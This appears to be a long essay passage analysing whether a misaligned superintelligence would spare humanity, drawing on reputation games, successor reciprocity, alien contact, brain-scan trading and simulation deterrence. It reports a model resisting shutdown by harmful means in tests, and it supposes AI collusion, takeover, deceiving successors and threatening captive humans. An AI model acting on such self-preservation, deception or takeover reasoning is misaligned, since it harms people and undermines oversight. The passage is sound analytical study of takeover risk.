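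If AI agents gave up profitable deals to avoid a partner that had exploited someone helpless, that would count against Soares. People do something similar, as the UNICEF experiment showed. A good test would also show the agents that the exploiter had kept every promise to its equals. If they still refused to deal with it, they would be punishers in Soares's sense. If they refused only when they lacked that evidence, they would just be protecting themselves. That would still help humans, but only until AIs found better ways to check whether they could trust each other.

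It might also be hard to build an AI that is trustworthy only toward those who can catch it cheating. Researchers could test this by training models to cheat supervisors who can't detect it, then checking whether the models also start cheating supervisors who can. If they did, an AI's mistreatment of humans would be a useful warning to other AIs that it might cheat them too.

### Whose complaints would count?

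AIs that couldn't read each other's minds might rely on ratings, as online shoppers do. Filan (2025), in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, asked Salib, a co-author of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, whether reputation could do most of what contract law does. Salib answered that reputation works best in close communities where the same people repeatedly make small deals. He thinks a complex economy of strangers is much harder to build without law. AI agents don't have that legal protection. Salib says that if OpenAI emptied a digital wallet its agent had been using, the law would treat the money as the company's.

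Ratings also tend to reflect how an agent treats its customers. A merchant could have a perfect score on Amazon while dumping waste in a river, because the people downstream never bought anything. Humans who no longer traded with AIs would be in the same position. A registry of AI agents like ERC-8004 could help them only if it accepted complaints from bystanders and could verify them, and if other agents had a reason to read those complaints. An AI choosing a supplier needs to know whether the supplier delivers, but harm to bystanders matters to it only if it cares about them or might become one.

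### Competition for what humans make

Rival AIs could restrain each other without caring about reputation. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models AIs that want zinc, which humans own and produce. Each AI is too strong for humans to punish, but humans can move to a rival's territory. An AI that steals everything gets S in the first year, but many people then leave, and it gets only s in each later year. If it takes a moderate share instead, people stay and it gets T every year, where S > T > s.

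Let δ be how much the AI values next year's gains compared with this year's, from 0 to 1. Taking a moderate share forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore holds back when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, if S is 100, T is 40 and s is 20, it holds back as long as δ is at least 0.75. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

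In this model, the rival only has to offer people a better place to live. It doesn't need to know or care how the first AI treated anyone. An AI restrained only in this way therefore has no reason to look after people who can't work, such as the very old. A reputation for kindness, by contrast, might depend on exactly how it treated them.

It also disappears if humans stop making anything AIs want. T and s are then both zero, and the condition becomes δS ≥ S, which is false for any δ below 1, so the AI takes everything at once. Thompson replies that humans could stay useful even if AIs were better at every job, because an AI might have more valuable things to do than make zinc. That may not last, since the AI could build a simpler machine that made zinc using less land and energy than a person needs.

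Thompson then considers what happens without rivals, when the AIs collude or one dominates and humans can't flee. A patient AI still takes only a share, under the same formula, because people who lose everything produce less. If an AI has only one chance to take what humans have, humans can produce just enough to live on until it pays them in advance. He concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI and humans who can neither punish it nor leave. Humans who avoid that outcome may still not have much freedom. Thompson acknowledges that the AI could be a slave-owner who keeps its workers healthy because they produce more.

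### From two AIs to thousands

Copies that all want the same thing would be no better for humans than a single AI, because they would have no rivals whose trust they needed to earn. Two rival AIs might each stop the other from seizing human property, because the extra resources would make the other too strong. But they could also agree to split the property, and no other powerful agent would be left to trust them less for it.

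Thousands of AIs with different goals and abilities would give humans a better chance. Some would be weak enough to fear being mistreated next, and the strong would find it harder to persuade all of them that only humans were at risk. But AIs with little else in common might unite against humans. Assadi thinks this is most likely if people deny AIs any rights, since slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate killing. In 1804, for example, Haiti's ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of all the French there.

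Humans would be much safer with an ally among the AIs. Chakrabarti (2025), in an open letter asking future AIs to spare humanity, warns them that another AI loyal to humans might be hiding. Such an ally would punish mistreatment because it cared about the victims, so it wouldn't need to infer anything about the offender's honesty. It might not need much power. Suppose it refuses to trade with any AI that harms people, and that its trade is worth 0.1% of another AI's resources. Sparing humans might take only a billionth of those resources, so the other AI would lose a million times more by harming them.

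A race between AIs could reverse this calculation. If moving people to safety would let a rival get ahead and claim 1% of what the AI would otherwise own, the AI would lose less by giving up its ally's trade. The AIs could solve this by all agreeing to spare humans, so that none fell behind by doing so. Each would then have a selfish reason to watch the others and punish cheaters. But AIs able to make and enforce that agreement could also agree to divide up the land humans live on, which would leave each of them with more.

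## Would an AI spare its makers so that its own successors spare it?

An AI can't bargain with a successor that doesn't exist yet, whereas rival AIs can bargain with one another over what humans own. If the successor became strong enough to ignore the AI, the AI would be as helpless as humans are in the reputation argument.

In the open letter to future AIs, Chakrabarti suggests that an AI could protect itself by sparing humanity, because this would help establish a norm that created agents don't eliminate their creators. The AI's own creations might then follow the norm to reduce the threat from the agents they create in turn. This would give the AI a self-interested reason to follow Good's Meta-Golden Rule, with its own creations as the superiors. However, Chakrabarti allows an exception for "overridingly strong reasons", and a superintelligence could probably find such reasons.

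### The pension game

Pensions work in a similar way. Workers support pensioners who will never repay them, and rely on the next generation of workers to support them in turn. The economist Peter Hammond analysed a simple version in 1975, and *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment* (Offerman, Potters and Verbon, 1998) reports an experiment that tested it on Dutch students. Players take turns, and each decides only once whether to support the previous player. The table shows what a player earns, in guilders.

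| Player's choice | If the next player supports them | If the next player refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Support the previous player | 50 | 15 |
| Refuse | 70 | 30 |

Supporting the previous player costs 15 or 20 guilders, depending on what the next player does, so a player who expects the next one to ignore the past should refuse. If everyone refuses, everyone gets 30. But suppose each player supports the previous one only if every earlier player gave support too. Then a player who gives support gets 50 and one who refuses gets 30, so even a selfish player gives it. The threat to withhold support from someone who refused is believable because the next player saves money by carrying it out.

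Other economists have extended this result. *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (Cremer 1986) argues that people with limited careers cooperate more if their organisation never ends. *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori 1992) shows that players with finite lives can sustain almost any outcome that benefits them all, if their lives and the periods in which they overlap are long enough. The overlap between an AI and its successor might be too short for this. If the successor overtook the AI within weeks, the two would have little time to deal with each other as equals.

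### When sparing humans would pay

Let c be what the AI gives up by sparing humans, and b what it gains if its successor spares it. Let p be the chance that it will face a stronger successor that is free to choose, and q the chance that such a successor follows the rule, sparing the AI only if the AI spared humans. Any other successor would treat the AI the same either way, so sparing humans gains the AI b with probability pq, and is worthwhile when

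pqb > c

Suppose that sparing humans takes 10 units of resources and the successor's mercy is worth 1,000. If p is 20% and q is 10%, the expected gain is 20 units, which is more than the 10 units used, so the AI should spare humans. If q is only 2%, the expected gain falls to 4 units, and the AI shouldn't spare them.

Mercy may be worth much less than that to a misaligned AI. A successor that copied the AI's conduct would leave it only about the same share of resources as the AI had left humans, perhaps a billionth. People could live well on that, but a paperclip maximiser would value that share only for the paperclips it could make from it. If the successor controlled only as much as the AI once had, b would equal c, and the condition could never hold, because neither p nor q can exceed 1. With p at 20% and q at 10%, the successor would have to control more than 50 times as much as the AI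 did.

The pension game doesn't have this problem, because support is worth 35 or 40 guilders to the player who receives it, about twice what it costs the giver. An AI would be in a similar position if it wanted something that a small reserve could provide, such as its own survival.

### Would the AI need its successor's goodwill?

An AI that could copy its goals into its successor would not need the rule. A paperclip maximiser whose successor also wanted paperclips would not object if the successor dismantled it for parts. So p should count only successors with different goals. If the AI in the example above is 95% sure that it can pass on its goals, p falls from 20% to 1%, the expected gain falls from 20 units to 1, and the AI has no reason to spare humans.

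One AI model's reaction to the prospect of replacement hints at this. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that its model Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence in fictional test scenarios, especially when its replacement would not share its values. It preferred ethical means, but sometimes did harmful things to avoid shutdown when it had no other option. The model still objected to some extent when its values would survive, so it was not behaving quite like a paperclip maximiser.

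An AI that could not pass its goals on would have a strong reason not to build a more powerful successor. It might build one anyway if rivals were about to overtake it. Chakrabarti gives another reason why p might not be zero. The speed of light limits an AI's control over distant agents. An order takes 1,000 years to reach a colony 1,000 light-years away, and the colony's goals could change in the meantime. The AI could keep sending ships with fresh copies of its goals, but a colony that had already changed might turn them away.

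The chain also needs to have no known end. An AI that had reached the limits of technology and expected nothing stronger ever to exist would have no successor to impress. If earlier generations foresaw this, each would lose its reason to follow the rule, starting with the last and working backward, as happens with the chain store's threats in Selten's reasoning. Each generation only needs to think that another might follow. But a superintelligence may understand the limits of technology fairly well, and it could also make itself the last generation by preventing anyone from building another.

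### Who would go first?

Even if all the conditions hold, agents might never start following the rule. In the pension game, no player gains by switching alone, whether everyone else supports the previous player or everyone else refuses. Hammond thought players would see that cooperation was in their interest and settle on it, but the Dutch students mostly did not.

Offerman and colleagues recruited 77 students. After each choice there was a 10% chance that the game would end, so nobody knew who would be last. The students supported the previous player in only 16% of choices. Another set of students first read a recommendation to follow the rule, with an explanation of why it would pay if everyone did. This raised the share to 37%. Even then, those who gave support earned 36 guilders on average, while those who refused earned 42.50.

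The students also wrote down full strategies, which show why the advice had so little effect. About half of those who read it based their choice on what earlier players had done, but 42% planned to refuse no matter what. Under the rule, a single refusal makes every later follower refuse too. When the researchers combined the strategies at random a million times, support started at 37% and soon dropped to 7%, below the 18% among students given no advice. A more forgiving rule, under which players don't punish someone for punishing a refuser, raised the average to 23%.

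*An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) also gives the theory little support. It compared groups that replaced one member at a time with groups that replaced both members at once. Newcomers to the first kind of group responded to its history, as they should in theory, but cooperation rose only slightly, if at all.

The first player in the pension game makes no choice and receives whatever the second player gives. Humans are in much the same position, since nobody made them the way they make AIs, so the AI is the second player. It would have to give support before anyone had shown that the rule existed. Some students invented their own versions of the rule, and 10 of those 14 versions told the second player to refuse, even though the students who wrote them were willing to continue a chain of support that had already started.

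A superintelligence would reason better than the students and, unlike them, might design the next player. It could try to build a successor that followed the rule. But if it could do that reliably, it could presumably also build one that was loyal to it, and then it would gain nothing by sparing humans.

### Would the successor put the AI in the same class as humans?

The successor must also know what the AI did and what happened before that. If each generation can see only how the last one acted, the rule has the same flaw as image scoring. A refusal meant as punishment looks like any other refusal, so refusals go unpunished.

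*Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model* (Bhaskar, 1998) shows that even mild limits on what players know about the past can rule out support between generations if players don't randomise their choices. Randomising makes support possible again, but fragile. *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2012) studies the same difficulty in a wider class of games.

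Superintelligences could keep far longer records than people do. But a successor would get much of its history from the AI that built it, and that AI could falsely teach it that humans had died out on their own.

Even a successor with a perfect record of the AI's conduct might not care how it had treated humans. The successor could follow a rule of sparing any earlier AI and treat humans as a different kind of thing, so the AI would be safe whether or not it had spared humans. Or the successor could judge the AI only by how it had treated earlier AIs, and the AI could then earn mercy by preserving a few old models. If the AI thinks these two rules and the one that covers humans are equally likely, q is only a third. The AI would also prefer to start a rule that covered only AIs, because that rule would protect the AI just as well and leave it free to use what humans have.

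The chain might not protect humans for long in any case. In the pension game, each generation supports only the one just before it. If AIs did the same, the AI would spare humans, but its successor could spare the AI and kill the humans without breaking the rule. Humans need every later generation to spare them. If each generation had a 90% chance of sparing humans, they would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten generations.

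Chakrabarti admits that an AI could reasonably object that people have not always treated weaker forms of life well. Chakrabarti replies in the letter that humanity is a work in progress, but calls this reply inadequate. A successor that held humans' treatment of weaker life against them might excuse an AI that had killed them.

### How people treat AIs now

People are already deciding how to treat AIs that are weaker than they are, and future AIs will be able to read about it. Chakrabarti's letter includes its authors' personal promise to be kind to any AI that deserves moral concern and comes under their power, though they can't promise the same for the rest of civilisation.

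AI companies have taken some steps, mostly for other stated reasons. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily itself, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they have about future models, though it did not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement. Its answers included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users who had grown attached to a model, and Anthropic worked on both. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The commentator Zvi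 Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed the promises as going beyond anything he had seen at other laboratories.

Anthropic gave four reasons: models that expect to be replaced may misbehave to avoid it, some users value particular models, researchers can learn from old ones, and, most speculatively, models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic did not list earning the goodwill of future AIs as a reason.

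In October 2026, Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the ban covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose, and exempts ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and model testing. The policy doesn't explicitly mention model welfare, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026).

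The SmarterArticles blog post *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) suggests that the ban might protect the models, the users themselves, or everyone else, including future models that will learn from the record of how people treated present ones. That last idea is the blog's, not Anthropic's. Training on a record of kindness might change a future AI's goals, whereas the reputation argument applies to an AI that already has its goals and considers only its own gain. Once secure, such an AI would have no selfish reason to reward humans for having been kind to its predecessors.

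Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks concern for models could make people less safe. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) argues that AIs are not conscious and that Anthropic is in effect training Claude to believe that it might be conscious and that humans might owe it a duty of care. He expects an AI trained this way to act as if entitled to freedoms and rights, and doubts that anyone could control it once it was more capable than humanity. He has since repeated his opposition in a podcast interview, which TechSpot covered in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026).

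He objects mainly to what companies teach their models. A company could store old weights without telling new models that they have rights, although new models would probably read about the policy anyway. If he is right, a precedent meant to make future AIs grateful could instead give them grievances.

Olle Häggström, a co-author of the 2023 letter on which Chakrabarti's is based, takes the possible welfare of models seriously but rejects one of Anthropic's other reasons. In *On model weight preservation*, he argues that if people have to adopt a policy because an AI might otherwise become dangerous, they should not have built and released that AI. The same objection would apply to anyone who was kind to AIs only because they feared what later ones might do.

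A good record could be more useful with an AI that is misaligned but still too weak to take over. Some AI safety researchers want laboratories to build a reputation for honesty with AIs, so that such an AI would believe an offer of a reward for revealing its real goals. This exchange would be direct reciprocity, since each side still has something the other wants. Such a reputation is hard to combine with safety testing, which often depends on deceiving models, as the fictional scenarios given to Claude Opus 4 did.

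Promises to AIs can also turn out dangerous to keep. Häggström imagines that Anthropic releases a model and later discovers that the model is extremely good at something like designing biological weapons. Someone could steal the stored weights, or the model could escape with them, so the company might need to delete them. He concludes that Anthropic should not have promised to keep the weights. A laboratory that wants future AIs to trust it would do better to promise less or state the exceptions in advance.

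## Would an alien civilisation learn how humans were treated, and would it care?

An AI that never built a stronger successor might still meet an equally powerful alien civilisation. It could merge with its rivals on Earth and copy its goals into its successors, but it could not control whether aliens existed or what they wanted. Defenders of the reputation argument rely on that uncertainty, so it matters how likely a meeting is and how long the AI would have to wait for one.

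### Is there anyone to meet?

The best-known reason to expect company comes from Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They begin with a puzzle about timing. To produce a civilisation, a planet may have to pass through several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would normally take far longer than the planet stays habitable. If there are n of these steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to

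Tⁿ

Their middle estimate for n is 6, so a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Most stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting about 2,000 times as long. If planets around the longest-lived stars can support advanced life, more than 99% of it should appear after today, so the early arrival of humans needs an explanation.

Hanson and colleagues argue that new civilisations can arise only until "grabby" ones fill the universe. Grabby civilisations spread fast, visibly change the regions they hold and prevent others from arising there, so any civilisation that sees an empty sky must be early. In their model, grabby civilisations are not visible to humans because they expand at more than half the speed of light, and have usually taken over the places from which they could be seen.

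On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already hold 40–50% of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Humanity's descendants, or an AI that had replaced them, could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. In one scenario, with n at 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, 1% of first meetings happen within 19 million years, a quarter within about 490 million and three quarters within 2.2 billion.

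*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) argues that beings like humans were a more predictable result of evolution than the model implies. If that is right, the evidence for a deadline would be weaker, but civilisations would also be more common.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, are much less confident that other civilisations exist. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying best guesses for factors such as the share of planets where life begins. The paper shows with a toy example how this misleads. Suppose there are nine factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying their averages gives one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, which makes an empty galaxy practically impossible. But if the factors can vary over their whole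 range, 21% of simulated galaxies are empty, because a few low factors are enough to make the product tiny.

The real factors are extremely uncertain, especially how easily life begins. The table gives their results along with a newer estimate from *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (Baak and Snoek, 2026).

| Estimate | Chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy | Chance that it is alone in the observable universe |
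|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and colleagues, before considering that we see no aliens | 52% | 38% |
| Sandberg and colleagues, after considering it | 53–99.6% | 39–85% |
| Baak and Snoek's version of the first row | 48% | 26% |
| The same, with humanity's existence as evidence | 32% | 2.4% |

Baak and Snoek argue that humanity's existence is evidence against theories on which civilisations hardly ever arise. They compare it to a coin landing heads many times in a row, which is evidence that the coin has two heads even though the flips have already happened. They discard any theory that predicts an average of fewer than 0.051 civilisations in the observable universe, because humanity would then have had less than a 5% chance of existing.

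The weak point is the choice of the observable universe. Suppose the whole universe contains a trillion regions of that size, and one in a million of them produces a civilisation. There would be a million civilisations, and nearly all of them would see no others. Baak and Snoek would discard this theory, although it predicts many people in our position.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) also infer less from our existence in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. A universe with more observers is more likely to contain someone with exactly your memories, but that person makes up a smaller share of everyone who might have been reasoning about the question. These two effects cancel in their method, so it doesn't automatically favour universes with more observers. They conclude that life could still be very rare even though it started early on Earth.

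The empty sky may also be weaker evidence against alien civilisations than it looks. An infrared survey searched for galaxies in which a civilisation had turned much of the starlight into waste heat, and found no obvious cases. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out that this result counts against conspicuous civilisations but not against machines that spread quietly.

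An AI deciding whether to spare humans doesn't need to settle any of this. Even if it is 85% sure that it is alone, a 15% chance of company is large compared with the price of sparing people. If sparing them takes a billionth of its resources and could earn a reward of 1%, the overall chance of the reward has to be only one in ten million, as before. Given a 15% chance that aliens exist, the chance that they learn what happened and respond has to be only about one in 1.5 million. (Some of those aliens would be too far away for the AI ever to reach, which raises the bar a little.)

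### A border hundreds of millions of light years away

Two expanding civilisations would first meet at their borders, and Earth would be deep inside the AI's territory. At the galaxy density that Hanson and colleagues use, a territory of 100,000 to 30 million galaxies is a sphere with a radius of about 230 million to 1.5 billion light years. An alien inspector would need at least that many years to travel from the border to Earth, and as many again to report back.

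*What can we say about the cosmic host* examines the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that advanced civilisations might share norms. It suggests that such norms may cover only what each side can verify at the border between them. Messages would also take so long to arrive that many dealings would be nearly one-off, which weakens any threat to stop cooperating later. An AI that wanted credit for sparing humans could settle some of them near its borders, where aliens could meet them. It would then have less reason to look after the ones at home.

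If the AI killed humanity, 500 million years could pass before it met the aliens. It might redesign itself many times in that period, so the killing would be weak evidence of how it would act when they met. Living humans would be more recent evidence, because the AI would have had to keep sparing them until the aliens arrived.

To benefit the AI, a good reputation would also have to change what happens when the two civilisations meet. Hanson and colleagues make no assumption about this, and allow that civilisations might fight or keep a peaceful border. If each side stops where it meets the other and keeps what it has, the AI gains nothing from having spared humans.

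Because the wait is so long, sparing humans is also worthwhile only if the AI is patient enough. With the same sacrifice and reward, and a one-in-a-million chance of getting the reward, an AI that didn't mind waiting would expect to gain ten times what it gave up. If the reward is 200 million years away, sparing humans is still worthwhile as long as the AI's concern for the future falls by less than about 1.1% per million years. If it is 2 billion years away, the limit is about 0.1%. If the AI's concern fell by 1% per year, it would divide the reward by a number with more than 870,000 digits, even for the shorter wait. A paperclip maximiser that valued every paperclip equally, whenever it was made, would not discount the reward for delay.

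### Keeping humans just in case

The proposal that AIs should "preserve progenitors" assumes only that a superintelligence could not be sure when or where it might meet other agents, or how they would reason. It doesn't require aliens to exist. Treating humans well is then mainly a hedge. If the AI had killed its makers, other agents might consider it ruthless and incapable of restraint, and shut it out of coalitions and agreements to share resources. It might also meet an AI that was loyal to its own makers and wanted to punish AIs that had killed theirs.

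The author's other main reason, which Turchin also gives, is that sparing humans keeps the AI's options open. For example, aliens might want information about human evolution and culture, and the AI could trade it.

This reason could last for billions of years. An AI might give a 50% chance to Hanson and colleagues' half-light-speed scenario and otherwise expect to be alone. After 2.2 billion years without a meeting, it should still give the scenario a 20% chance, because a quarter of first meetings in that scenario happen later than that.

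The author raises several objections besides the danger humans might pose and the risk of forged evidence. Humans might matter to bargaining superintelligences about as much as honey bees have mattered to people. Governments sometimes quarrel over animals, as when Australia opposed Japanese whaling, but the animals' own needs usually come second. People might also destroy themselves with new weapons before any AI could think about distant aliens, or make the world so unstable that the AI's first priority would be to disarm them.

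The author also admits that "preserve progenitors" is vague. It could mean that humanity flourishes, or that the AI keeps a few people at bare subsistence while it expands without them. Some would consider a long, joyless captivity worse than extinction. The author claims only that the policy might bring a temporary reprieve.

### Telling the aliens in advance

Humans might be able to make the hedge more attractive. James_Miller and avturchin (2025), in *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, propose broadcasting a message to aliens while people still control the transmitters. (avturchin is Alexey Turchin, who wrote the message to future AIs.) The broadcast would warn aliens never to run any code or build any design that Earth sends them, in case a misaligned AI sent it. It would also ask them to "treat an AI more favorably if it has treated its creators well", and promise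 that humans would apply the same rule to AIs the aliens made.

*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* suggests aiming the warning at the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, partly because nearby aliens probably know about us already. If the AI's ships travelled at 90% of the speed of light, aliens there would have about 280,000 years to prepare between the arrival of the warning and the arrival of the ships. One comment on the paper suggests that the aliens might thank humanity by avenging it. They would be repaying the warning, so they would not need to judge the AI's character.

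But the plan is aimed mostly at the AI on Earth. After the message was sent, the AI would have to wait about five million years before it could take Andromeda's silence as a sign that nobody was there. The message would also probably end up in the AI's training data and might lead it to think more about aliens. A defender of the plan compares this to shouting out of an open window that Jack is in the room and about to kill you. You don't know whether the police are outside, but you hope Jack will worry that they are.

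Several readers doubted that anyone in Andromeda could detect a message from Earth. Sandberg and colleagues cite estimates that aliens could detect a deliberate message, like the one astronomers sent from the Arecibo telescope, from about 100 to 4,800 light years away. Andromeda is more than 500 times as far as the upper figure. Since signals weaken with the square of distance, the aliens would need a receiver with at least 270,000 times the collecting area that the estimate assumes. James_Miller and avturchin's supporters reply that an advanced civilisation could build a receiver as large as a shell around a star, but another reader asked why it would bother.

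The message may also be redundant, because any civilisation a million years ahead of us could have filled the galaxy with probes and already be watching. A superintelligence would know that it might have witnesses even if nobody had made a broadcast.

An AI that worked out how faint the broadcast was would hardly take it seriously. It could also read the rule on the internet, so the broadcast adds only the small chance that aliens receive the rule and adopt it. They would have little incentive to adopt it, because the humans who promised to return the favour could do so only if they had kept control of their own AI.

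### Would the aliens care?

The aliens might be misaligned AIs themselves. Our AI would have some evidence of this, since it would know that its own makers had failed to align it. If it began by treating every success rate for alignment, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely, this one failure should lower its estimate of the success rate from a half to a third.

A misaligned alien AI would have no sympathy for humans, but it might still want a trustworthy neighbour. However, if it had killed its own makers and kept its agreements ever since, it would know that an AI can do both, and it would have little reason to distrust another AI for killing its makers.

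Aliens who had kept control of their AIs might be kinder, but they might not care about humans in particular. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that the aliens would have to be sad about humanity's absence in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for. The commenter sees only a 5–10% chance that aliens would give an AI even a slight reason to keep humans, through actual trade or bargains made without contact.

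The arithmetic supports the commenter's point. If the AI ends up with 100,000 to 30 million galaxies of average size, a billionth of its resources is still equivalent to 10,000 to 3 million stars. Aliens who wanted to make sparing humans worthwhile would have to offer something worth at least that much to the AI. If all they wanted was happiness, they could use that many stars to support far more than eight billion happy beings of their own. They might do better to offer something that required little sacrifice, such as a promise not to attack.

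Greenblatt thinks it plausible that nearly all powerful agents would have better uses for their resources than rescuing humans. But he notes that it might be enough if a tiny fraction of them spent a reasonable share of their resources on it. A civilisation that wanted to preserve every intelligent species, much as people preserve old languages, might count humans as irreplaceable.

Some civilisations might not respond to anyone. *What can we say about the cosmic host* describes possibilities such as civilisations that hide because they fear attack, leave others alone on principle, or shut down most of their activity for billions of years until the universe is colder and they can compute more efficiently.

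### Selling scans

If some aliens care about humans, the AI could profit from that without a good reputation. Soares suggests that an AI might scan people's brains before killing them and keep the scans, in case it later meets aliens willing to trade paperclips for them. The aliens might then revive the people and give them somewhere to live. He stresses that this would depend on the aliens' compassion, and that the humans would not have bargained with the AI.

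Selling the scans requires much less than the reputation argument does. The aliens only have to check that the scans are genuine, which they can do at the border. They don't have to trust the AI or approve of how it got the scans. The AI still has to be patient enough to wait for a buyer, but it doesn't have to keep anyone alive in the meantime.

A market for scans could even make killing more attractive. Suppose aliens would pay 100 units for scans of a group of people and 120 for the same people alive. Storing the scans costs the AI 1 unit, and looking after the people costs it 50. The AI would make 99 units from the scans and 70 from the living people, so it would scan everyone and shut down the shelters. To save lives, the aliens would have to pay at least 49 units more for living people than for scans, or refuse to buy from an AI that had killed them. But if they refused, people who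 existed only as scans might never wake up.

Alien buyers might also want the scans for research, in which case they would not need to give the people in them a good life. And an AI that knew its neighbours cared about humans could threaten to hurt the people it held unless the neighbours met its demands. Greenblatt mentions threats as one of the few reasons anyone might want to harm such a powerless group. He thinks this is unlikely but warns that the result would probably be worse than death.

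Kind aliens could reduce these dangers by announcing that they would pay well for living humans, less for scans of them, and nothing in response to threats. But the AI would have to hear the announcement before it decided what to do with people, and even a reply from Andromeda would arrive about five million years after humans asked for one.

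## Would the chance of being in a simulation make an AI treat humans well?

An AI might wait hundreds of millions of years to meet aliens, but simulators could be watching it already. It couldn't hide a massacre from whoever was computing its world, or fool them with a forged record, so p(learns) would be close to one. The argument then depends on how likely simulators are to exist and to reward an AI for sparing humans.

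### The simulation argument

The best-known reason to take simulators seriously comes from a 2003 paper by Bostrom. He supposes that a technologically mature civilisation could run a huge number of simulations of people like its ancestors, in enough detail to make those people conscious. One of three things must then be true: almost no civilisations like ours survive to that stage, almost none of the survivors run many such simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. If a civilisation runs 999 simulations of its own past, someone who can't tell these from the original should put the chance of living in the original at one in 1,000.

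Bostrom then suggested that simulated people might have a reason to behave well, in case their simulators reward or punish them. The simulators would have the same reason, because they couldn't rule out that they were simulated too. Even people whom nobody was simulating would have it, since they couldn't know that. This is close to Good's Meta-Golden Rule, with simulators as the superiors.

People who find the argument convincing rarely act on it. Rolf Nelson, who wrote the blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), joked that nobody had ever changed how they lived after reading Bostrom's paper, but he thought an AI might act differently because of it.

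### Deterring an AI with a copy of itself

Nelson's idea resembles a thought experiment that the philosopher Adam Elga published in 2004. Dr Evil, safe in a base on the Moon, is about to destroy Earth. He learns that philosophers on Earth have made an exact duplicate of him in a replica of the base, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Dr Evil can't tell whether he is the duplicate. Elga concluded that Dr Evil should surrender, but was "not entirely comfortable" with this. Nelson guessed that Elga wouldn't surrender in Dr Evil's place.

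In 2007 Nelson made a public promise aimed at any future misaligned AI. If humanity built a friendly AI instead, he would ask it to recreate the misaligned one in a simulation, at the moment when it could wipe people out. He would switch off the copy if it tried to kill them, and let it pursue its goal if it spared them. A real misaligned AI that had read the promise couldn't be sure it wasn't the copy.

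In one companion post to *Adam Elga on deterrence*, an AI scores 1 if it seizes everything and 0.999 if it takes control but leaves people free. If simulators would cut its score to 0 for harming people, the AI does better by sparing them when it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is above 0.1%.

Nelson gave his plan only a small chance of success and listed ways an AI might be immune to it. It might destroy the world before thinking about simulations. Its makers might have programmed it to assume that its world was real, or it might have a goal of never letting anyone manipulate it with rewards or punishments. Turchin adds that the AI might not believe Nelson would ever control a friendly AI.

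Bostrom discussed the same possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and called it "anthropic capture". An AI is captured in this sense if it thinks it may be in a simulation and therefore tries to behave as its simulators would want. (The word "anthropic" here refers to reasoning about one's place among all observers, and has nothing to do with the company.)

### Matolcsi's offer

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) replaces Nelson's punishment with a reward. He imagines a future in which humans build a superintelligence that shares their goals and then settle a large part of the universe. They use a little of their wealth to simulate many societies that are about to build superintelligence. The simulations only have to fool a young AI that is just clever enough to take over its world. If computers couldn't run simulations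 that convincing, the civilisation could let life evolve on real planets under fake stars.

Whenever a misaligned AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the simulators watch how it behaves. To earn the reward, it must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave people alone. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm humans and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes much more intelligent or starts testing whether its world is real. If it complies, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets to use as it likes, as long as it doesn't torture anyone. If it doesn't comply, they stop it and give it at most a server to run on.

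If humans fail and a misaligned AI takes over the real Earth, it can't tell its situation from that of the simulated AIs, so it makes the commitment too. As it spreads through space, it will become more confident that its world is real, because few simulators would bother to create so much. But by then it can no longer go back on its commitment.

Let s be the chance, as the AI sees it, that it is in one of these simulations. Sparing humans loses it one planet if its world is real and gains it ten if its world is simulated. A paperclip maximiser should therefore spare humans when

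10s > 1 − s

which is true when s is above 1/11, or about 9%. If s is 50%, sparing humans gains the AI 4.5 planets on average.

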